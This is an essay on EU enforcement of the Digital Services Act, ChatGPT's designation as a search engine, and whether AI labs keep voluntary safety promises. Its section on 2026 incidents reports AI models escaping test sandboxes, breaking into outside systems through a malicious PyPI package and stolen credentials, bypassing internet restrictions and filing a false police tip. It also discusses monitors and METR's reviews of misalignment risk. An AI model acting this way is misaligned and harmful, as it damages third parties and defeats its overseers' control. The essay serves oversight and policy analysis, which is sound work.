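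The Commission tends to investigate the duties it most suspects companies of breaching, and its investigations can last for years. If auditors give no opinion on those duties during an investigation, the public has no independent assessment of them for that long. Albert cites a legal scholar, Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the law lets auditors withhold an opinion in this way. The Commission had not taken a position by December 2025.

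FTI, which does not follow the coalition's advice, showed that an auditor can reach conclusions during an investigation. In its first audit of X, it found that the company had not properly examined how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data risks but did not produce it. This was the only one of the first 19 audits with negative conclusions on systemic risk.

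X refused to carry out the recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second audit, it replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the coalition. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, and in KPMG's figures X had no negative conclusions on individual duties that year. At least some of the overall improvement therefore came from a change of auditor.

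The change of auditor was legal and not suspicious in itself. Other EU audit rules require companies to rotate their auditors, because a firm that stays too long may become too close to its client. Rotation on a fixed schedule protects the auditor's independence, but a company that can replace its auditor after a bad report can punish criticism. The DSA forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but the auditor's chance of being rehired can still depend on it. A public body could remove that pressure by choosing the auditors, even if companies still paid them.

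So far there is little evidence that critical auditors routinely lose their clients. Of the 19 services with two published audits by late 2025, only X and AliExpress had changed firms, and most of the others had received negative opinions. Unlike X, Pornhub kept its auditor, FTI, which found in both 2025 and 2026 that it was failing to protect minors. Pornhub had again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected the argument but cannot force Pornhub to change.

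## Enforcing the rules, with ChatGPT as a worked case

Unlike an auditor, the European Commission can order Pornhub to change. It opened formal proceedings against the site in May 2025 and issued preliminary findings against it in March 2026. By late July it had not reached a final decision, which is a normal pace for a DSA case.

### From a question to a fine

A case usually starts with a request for information, in which the Commission asks a designated service how it handles a particular risk. A company that gives a false or misleading answer risks a fine of up to 1% of its yearly turnover. Many requests lead to no further action, and sometimes the request alone prompts a company to change its practices. In March 2024 the Commission asked LinkedIn about its targeted advertising, and by early June LinkedIn had announced a change.

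If the answers leave the Commission suspicious, it can open formal proceedings. It can then order a company to preserve documents, as it did with TikTok over the Romanian elections, or to open its technical interfaces, as it did with X. Opening proceedings does not mean the company has broken the law. The Commission sets out its case in preliminary findings, which the company can answer.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI to show a public figure recommending an investment. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), people in the EU saw such advertisements billions of times, and the risk stayed largely the same through Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. Meta can now read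 the Commission's file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services. The proceedings began in April 2024, 31 months before the preliminary finding.

A case can end in a settlement, in which the company offers commitments and avoids a fine if the Commission accepts them. The commitments then become binding, and breaking one can itself lead to a fine, unlike breaking a commitment under a code of conduct.

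Without a settlement, the Commission can issue a non-compliance decision, order the company to change its practices and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The size of the fine depends on the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach.

### The fine on X

The Commission imposed the first fine under the DSA, €120 million, on X on 5 December 2025. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, describes breaches of three duties:

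- X sold blue checkmarks that misled users about who was behind an account. Anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking their identity, as SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains.
- Its public repository of advertisements was not transparent enough and did not work reliably.
- It obstructed researchers who wanted to use its public data.

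All of these duties are in the DSA itself, so the fine was not for leaving or breaking a code. The Commission left the disinformation part of the investigation open, perhaps because transparency duties are easier to enforce. Anyone can check whether an advertising repository works, but deciding whether a platform has done enough about lawful falsehoods takes a judgement that a court might disagree with.

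X got 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmarks and 90 to deal with the other breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission accepted X's action plan in July 2026. X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). A private standards body would not have to fight a foreign government over a penalty, but it could not penalise a company that had left.

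### TikTok's settlements

TikTok has settled with the Commission twice. In April 2024 it launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission suspected that the rewards were addictive, particularly for children, and that TikTok had not assessed the risk before the launch. On 22 April it opened proceedings and said it intended to impose interim measures, which are temporary orders for urgent cases. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. In August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently and not to launch a similar programme to get round that commitment.

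The other settlement concerned TikTok's advertising repository. TikTok promised to show advertisements as users see them, to add the targeting criteria that advertisers had chosen, and to update the repository within 24 hours. The Commission accepted these commitments on 5 December 2025, the same day it fined X partly for breaching the same duty. Cooperation seems to have saved TikTok money, although X's fine also covered two other breaches. The public got a better repository sooner than it would have through a court case, but the Commission made no formal finding that TikTok had broken the law.

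### Later decisions

The table shows how the cases had ended by late July 2026, according to the European Commission's enforcement log.

| Service and subject | Proceedings opened | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, rewards in TikTok Lite | April 2024 | Binding commitments, August 2024 | 3 months |
| AliExpress, several subjects | March 2024 | Binding commitments, June 2025 | 15 months |
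| TikTok, advertising repository | February 2024 | Binding commitments, December 2025 | 21 months |
| X, three transparency duties | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 24 months |
| Temu, illegal products | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 months |
| AliExpress, illegal products | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 months |

AliExpress appears twice because a settlement covers only the subjects it names. On the day the Commission accepted AliExpress's commitments, it also issued preliminary findings on the rest of the case. The resulting fine was the largest under the DSA at the time, according to *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026).

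A company can face further penalties after paying a fine. The Commission accepted Temu's action plan on 26 October 2026. The plan includes a new risk analysis, reliable measurements and a check on whether Temu's recommendations spread illegal goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). By mid-November, Temu faced new accusations and a possible second fine, as Radar Digital's *EU accuses Temu of failing to combat illegal products* reported.

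None of the three fines punished a company for spreading lawful but harmful content, which is the main concern of the disinformation code. The log also contains little evidence that companies are penalized for leaving a code. Google Search, YouTube, Bing and LinkedIn all dropped their fact-checking commitments in January 2025, and by July 2026 none of them had faced anything more serious than requests for information. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok kept at least some of those commitments and have all faced formal proceedings. Those proceedings began before the cuts and mostly concern other subjects, so keeping the commitments did not cause them, but it evidently did not provide much protection either.

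### When breaking a rule is cheaper

Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. The Commission can fine it at most 6% of that, or €1.2 billion. If complying with a duty would cost €100 million and the company cares only about money, it gains from complying only when the chance of the full fine exceeds 100 ÷ 1,200, or about 8%.

The full fine is unlikely, however, since the Commission has to keep the penalty in proportion to the breach. The threshold rises quickly as the expected fine falls:

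| Fine the company expects | Chance of a fine above which complying is cheaper |
|---|---|
| €1.2 billion (the cap) | 8% |
| €550 million (as for AliExpress) | 18% |
| €200 million (as for Temu) | 50% |
| €120 million (as for X) | 83% |

Delay weakens the incentive further. If the duty costs €100 million a year and a case takes two years, the company saves €200 million before it is fined. Even the maximum fine then deters it only if the chance of being fined is above 17%, and a fine of €200 million only cancels the saving.

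Once the Commission has issued its decision, it can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. For this company, that is about €2.7 million a day, or €1 billion a year, which is ten times the cost of complying. (People sometimes misread the Act's clumsy wording as 5% of annual turnover per day, which would bankrupt the company in weeks.) Because these penalties start only after the decision, they are good at ending a breach but do little to prevent one.

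The calculation leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and the months that senior staff spend answering the Commission, all of which are further reasons to comply. It also suggests that codes of conduct can help, even without raising the maximum fine, because audited figures in a common format make a breach easier to detect and a fine more likely.

### Why the Commission called ChatGPT a search engine

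On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in the DSA's strictest tier. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to the end of September. Both figures cover only ChatGPT's search features.

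OpenAI reported 120.4 million users in October 2025, so the user count was not in doubt. The Commission spent the next ten months deciding whether the DSA, adopted in 2022 a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, had a category for it. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that answers questions partly by searching the web, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The phrase "in any format" supports the Commission's case because it covers written answers as well as lists of links.

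Joan Barata objected to this reading before the designation. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, he argued that only some of ChatGPT's features are really search, and that helping someone find a page differs from writing an elaborate answer, even one that began with a search. The distinction is reasonable, but people use the answer in place of search results, and the risk of misleading a voter is at least as great.

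The obvious alternative was to call ChatGPT a platform, like a social network. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that this might have suited OpenAI. Platforms have some legal protection for what their users post, and the label would have implied that a model's answers are somebody else's content.

OpenAI did not contest the Commission's description of ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026). It would have had little encouragement to do so, since Zalando and Amazon had both lost challenges to their designations in the European Union's General Court and were appealing.

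### What OpenAI has to do

OpenAI must comply within four months of notification, by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission and Ireland's media regulator will supervise it together.

OpenAI has to assess how ChatGPT could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors, and users' physical and mental well-being. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources, because fundamental rights include media pluralism. A news site may lose its readers if ChatGPT summarises its articles so well that people don't click through to them.

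It then has to reduce the risks it finds. For elections, it might send voters to the official electoral authority for dates and polling places, and test its answers in Maltese and Estonian as carefully as in English, though the DSA prescribes neither measure.

A designated service must repeat its risk assessment every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* notes that this is harder for an AI company, which keeps updating its models and has little guidance to follow. OpenAI would hardly ever stop assessing if every update counted as such a feature, but if none did, the yearly assessment could describe a model that users no longer have.

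Several other duties suit a social network better than a chatbot:

| Duty | On a social network | On ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a version of recommendations that does not use profiling | A feed in order of date | Perhaps turning off memory, though ChatGPT would still use what the user has said in the same conversation |
| Give researchers access to public data | Public posts and comments | Much less to see, because most conversations are private |
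| Publish a repository of advertisements and their targeting | The age groups or interests an advertiser chose | Perhaps the conversation topics an advertiser chose |

Researchers vetted by a regulator can also request non-public data if they need it to study systemic risks. This access will probably matter more for ChatGPT than the right to public data.

The advertising duty is the most urgent, because OpenAI began showing advertisements in 31 European markets a week before the designation. The ads appear below answers on the free and cheapest plans and relate to the conversation's topic. Advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations where they want their ads to appear. A maker of sleeping pills, for instance, might ask for conversations about insomnia.

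The DSA requires a repository to show whether an advertisement was meant for "particular groups" of users and how the advertiser selected them. Olaizola Rosenblat expects OpenAI to argue that a context hint describes a conversation, not a group of people. She wants the Commission to issue guidelines that rule out that argument. Her reading serves the rule's purpose better, since people discussing their insomnia are the group the advertiser wants to reach, but OpenAI's would not be absurd.

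Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine also means the Commission cannot use two DSA rules against it, because they apply only to platforms. One bans advertising that profiles people by sensitive data, such as their health or political opinions. The other, which X broke with its checkmarks, bans deceptive design. EU data protection law still limits what OpenAI can do with sensitive data.

OpenAI must also set up an independent compliance department and pay for a yearly audit. The first designated services had to comply from August 2023, and their audits came out in late 2024. On the same schedule, the public would first see an audit of ChatGPT in the spring of 2028.

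### Search, or the whole chatbot?

It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives the example of a local election. The DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, but it may not apply when the user then discusses whom to vote for, even though misinformation is more likely there.

Vermeulen and Lemoine see room for a wider reading. The designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess a service's "related systems", which might include the chat function. The Commission has said that its investigative powers extend to related systems "where applicable", according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). However, there is a precedent for a narrower reading, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network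 and not for its private messages.

The designation applies to a service, not to the model behind it. A customer assistant that a bank builds on the same OpenAI model does not become part of ChatGPT. A separate EU law, the AI Act, regulates the model itself. But OpenAI cannot properly assess ChatGPT's search answers without examining the model that writes them, including how training affects which sources it relies on. The designation therefore brings the model under indirect scrutiny, at least for its role in search.

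The narrow reading would be hard to apply, because ChatGPT searches the web automatically for some questions and not others. Two people could ask the same question about a vaccine, and the DSA would protect only the one whose answer came with links. In theory, OpenAI could reduce its legal exposure by having ChatGPT answer sensitive questions without searching, which would make the answers less reliable. The Commission has a good reason to choose the wider reading, though a court may have to decide whether the text allows it.

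### Whether the existing codes fit a chatbot

OpenAI could sign the disinformation code to show that it is reducing risks. Parts of the code would suit ChatGPT, including the measures for search engines and a commitment on AI systems that generate or manipulate content. But most of the code's indicators, such as views before and after removal, assume that many people see the same post. ChatGPT writes a new answer for each person, so there is no post to remove.

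A chatbot needs a different kind of indicator. Testers could ask ChatGPT 1,000 questions about an election in each EU language and report how many answers were wrong. If 20 were wrong in French and 90 in Latvian, OpenAI would know that Latvian needed more work. An auditor could repeat the test. The code has no such indicator, so somebody would have to negotiate one, and OpenAI would know far more about the subject than anyone else involved.

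The hate speech code is a worse fit for chatbots. Its main target is for how quickly companies review notices about illegal posts, but usually only the user who prompted a chatbot sees its answer, and a user who wanted hateful material is unlikely to report it.

Mathias Vermeulen told Politico that the DSA might be "a tough reality check" for an industry used to voluntary safety frameworks and its own benchmarks, PYMNTS reported. He is right about the legal duties, but the benchmarks will change less than he implies, because DSA auditors also start from the ones a company sets for itself.

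### Grok and the speed of enforcement

The Commission is already investigating Grok, the chatbot built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. This produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The case is legally simpler than ChatGPT's because Grok is part of a designated platform, where users shared the images publicly. The Commission opened its investigation on 26 January 2026 and had not finished it by early December.

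Vergnolle asks what anyone can expect from the DSA on more contested harms if the Commission cannot enforce it against images like these. The question is fair, though ten months is not long compared with earlier cases, and a rushed decision might not survive in court. But the pace of those earlier cases is slow for AI. If the Commission opened proceedings against OpenAI in June 2027 and moved as fast as it did for its first three fines, it would reach a decision between January and October 2029. By then OpenAI would probably have replaced the model in question several times.

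A late decision could still force OpenAI to change how it assesses new models, and that change would remain in place after any one model was replaced. Interim measures are better suited to urgent dangers. TikTok suspended its rewards two days after the Commission threatened to impose such measures.

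## Checking whether AI companies keep their voluntary safety promises

Frontier labs have also made safety promises that no law required. Anyone who thinks a lab has broken one can usually do little more than collect and publish the evidence. Researchers have done this since 2025, and in the summer of 2026 the labs themselves published some unfavorable evidence about their own conduct.

### What the labs have promised

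In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. Four of the commitments cover safety and security. The companies agreed to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and one another, to protect their model weights, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The other four concern public trust and include labelling AI-generated content and reporting what models can and cannot do.

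The July version covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so it didn't apply to a lab's next model if that model was slightly weaker than GPT-4. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best existing model. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading labs pledged to write safety frameworks for severe risks. OpenAI (2023) had already described work on its own, the Preparedness Framework, in a progress report on its White House commitments. Frameworks usually tie safeguards to thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026, the first time an OpenAI model had received this rating, which requires stronger safeguards. With the right tools, Astra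 can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold and decided that Astra had met it.

Laws in California and the EU now require parts of AI companies' safety frameworks, though OpenAI (2026) says some practices in its own framework go beyond what the law requires.

### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. Meta and Amazon have also joined, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The Forum gives its members a place to share information about risks, as they had promised the White House.

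By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to protect their business. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that they were sharing information through it to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers in violation of the owner's terms of service and trains its own model on those answers. Each lab has a selfish reason to take part, since a warning from a rival may help it catch the same copier. By contrast, a lab that shares news of its own safety failures embarrasses itself, while its rivals get most of the benefit.

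There is no public sign that the Forum can discipline a member for breaking a safety promise. Even the chemical industry's association had the formal power to expel a company. Three of the Forum's four founders are now planning SAFA as a separate body, which suggests that they don't see the Forum as the right body to police standards.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The White House did not set up a system to monitor the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched for evidence on each of the 16 companies. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

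OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A lab that protected its model weights well but disclosed nothing would score zero, while a lab that published a description of mediocre security might get the point. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements secret. Some of the 16 companies also barely develop their own models. The 17% is therefore better evidence that companies disclose little about their security than that their weights are unprotected.

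The Forum's six members took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. Factors other than the Forum could explain their lead, since all six had also signed in the first round and most are very large companies with plenty of staff to write documents. Membership probably earned some points by itself, though, because two of the 30 indicators cover a forum or similar mechanism for sharing information.

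The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI might have red-teamed its models even if it hadn't promised the White House that it would. Wang and colleagues assessed companies at only one point in time, whereas King and Lenox could follow chemical companies' emissions over ten years. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them, and that companies report what they did, for example after six months.

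### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices more broadly, including some they never promised. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

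| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | D− | F |

The column on existential safety covers companies' plans for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. It counts for a sixth of the overall grade, and without it Anthropic would rise from a C+ to a B−. The labs say they are trying to build such AI, so it is fair to ask what they plan to do about the risks, though a reader who thinks it is far off might prefer the higher grade.

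Some of the indicators are harder to defend. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company can reject that statement without breaking a promise or running an unsafe lab. The individual grades are also confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

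The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. Wang and colleagues had the same problem. Both assessments rank OpenAI, Anthropic and Google well ahead of most other companies, but both give companies credit for publishing information, so their agreement is weaker confirmation of the ranking than it looks.

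### Rewriting the frameworks

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. This finding depends less on the experts' judgment, because anyone can check it by comparing versions of the companies' published frameworks.

In 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The Future of Life Institute describes version 3.0 of the policy as a "walk-back" of its pause commitments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes, including new thresholds for two of the most serious dangers. OpenAI has also revised its framework. In August, it called the rules outdated and said it was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models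 Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

| When | Lab | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Retreats from its commitment to pause |
| By June 2026 | Google DeepMind | Adds manipulation, misalignment and the lab's internal use of models, but weakens its pause commitment |
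| By August 2026 | Anthropic | Updates its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Begins rewriting its framework |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Proposes requiring structured safety documentation before frontier training continues |

(Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions.)

Some of these changes add protection. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the source of the September proposal, would require developers to set out the evidence that a training run is safe, as other safety-critical industries do. A full version of this is only a goal for now, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

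The labs also have a serious argument for making pauses conditional on other labs pausing too. A lab that stops alone falls behind, and if a less careful rival takes the lead, the public may be no safer. But if each lab will pause only when the others do, they can all continue development without breaking their promises. When Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, they did so on the condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

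Platforms that dropped measures from the EU's disinformation code still had a legal duty to reduce the same risks. A lab that weakens its safety framework has no such duty, except for the parts of the framework that the law now covers.

### An outsider reads the risk reports

Scorecards rely on what companies publish, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has also seen unpublished material. It reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a report on misalignment that Anthropic published in October 2025 as practice for obligations it might later impose on itself. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment by METR, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

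In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were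 one.

METR's review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A researcher with only the published text could not have reached that conclusion.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish such a critical review. The veto is still a bad arrangement, because readers would probably never hear of a review that a lab had blocked.

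The terms were better for METR's next assessment, in November, which looked at how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto publication or redact anything | Redact non-public information, with METR free to disclose that it had done so |
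| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers speed up, which is a reasonable safety concern as well as a commercial one. But with greater access, METR saw more that it could not publish, so readers had to take more of the assessment on trust.

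METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is of little use if the lab and a well-informed reviewer can't agree on whether a model has crossed it.

### The incidents of 2026

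On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Anthropic found in 141,006 test runs.

In three incidents, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and did have access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from the company to get further into its systems.

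Anthropic identified all three incidents by 24 July, began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. That was fast, but the earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | 9 September |
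| Three other models break into outside systems | From April | 30 July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 9 October |

Nearly all the delay in the July disclosure came before Anthropic knew about the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk tests, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A duty to monitor the tests would have reduced the delay more than a duty to report incidents within a few days of discovery, which would have made little difference.

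Anthropic missed the January incident in its July search and found it in August, while collecting transcripts for METR's independent investigation, which had not yet begun. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It gave METR wide access to transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information.

Anthropic's July account was too favourable to its models. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and contrasted them with OpenAI's. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. When researchers reran parts of the PyPI case with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured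 in July because its newest model stopped once it identified its target as real, but in most reruns that model kept attacking.

Anthropic corrected these mistakes itself and said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. But its first explanation made its models look better than the later evidence did, which is a good reason for an outsider to examine the transcripts.

A public body, Britain's AI Security Institute, was the first to report another case. On 4 August, it disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so it was also reporting on the risks of its own testing. Anthropic published a detailed analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October.

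The false police tip did less damage but drew more anger. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The instructions prohibited creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms. In the tip, the model wrote that it might have seen someone matching a suspect's description, though the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

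Much of what Anthropic disclosed went beyond what the law required. It published the PyPI transcript for other researchers to study. It also disclosed that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking, and that staff had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about faulty training tasks. OpenAI also deserves credit, because its disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its transcripts. A lab that never searched would have had nothing to disclose and might have looked safer than either company.

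### What the labs paused

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for several weeks. It added a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, and asked outside testers to commit to stricter practices, such as isolating the test environment and checking that isolation before each evaluation. Most of the paused work had resumed by the end of August. After the police tip, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

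In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was tightening network access and strengthening its monitoring. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. About a month later, an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In October it announced that it would cut off internet access during frontier training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

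OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

These pauses are evidence that the labs will sometimes slow down even if their rivals don't. Both had weakened their pledges to pause alone, yet both paused some of their work without waiting for an international agreement. But the pauses were partial and fairly short, and according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), "neither is stopping". They also came after models had reached outside systems, whereas a safety framework is supposed to trigger precautions beforehand.

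Each lab also decided for itself when it was safe to resume, which the owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant could not do after the plant was shut down.

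## Writing AI companies' own safety rules into law

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided on its own when to resume training, although both had signed an EU code that requires a lab to explain to a regulator why it went ahead with a model. The code is one way to give legal backing to rules that companies largely write themselves. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and penalises those that break them. Some scholars and legislators propose that the state license private verifiers and let the labs choose among them.

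### A code that companies did not draft

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives four duties to companies whose models are capable enough to pose systemic risks. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them, the companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. (The term "systemic risk" has its own meaning here. It covers dangers specific to the most capable models, such as help with building a biological weapon.)

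These duties are about as vague as those in the DSA. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed legal requirements for such models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Legislators kept the requirements and left the details to a code of practice.

Thirteen independent experts drew up this code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), whereas companies wrote the DSA codes themselves. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, and the experts went through four rounds of comments before publishing the text on 10 July 2025, two months after the legal deadline. The labs also had influence, since they met the drafters in separate workshops. But stalling would not have helped them, because Article 56 of the AI Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if nobody had finished an adequate code by August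 2025.

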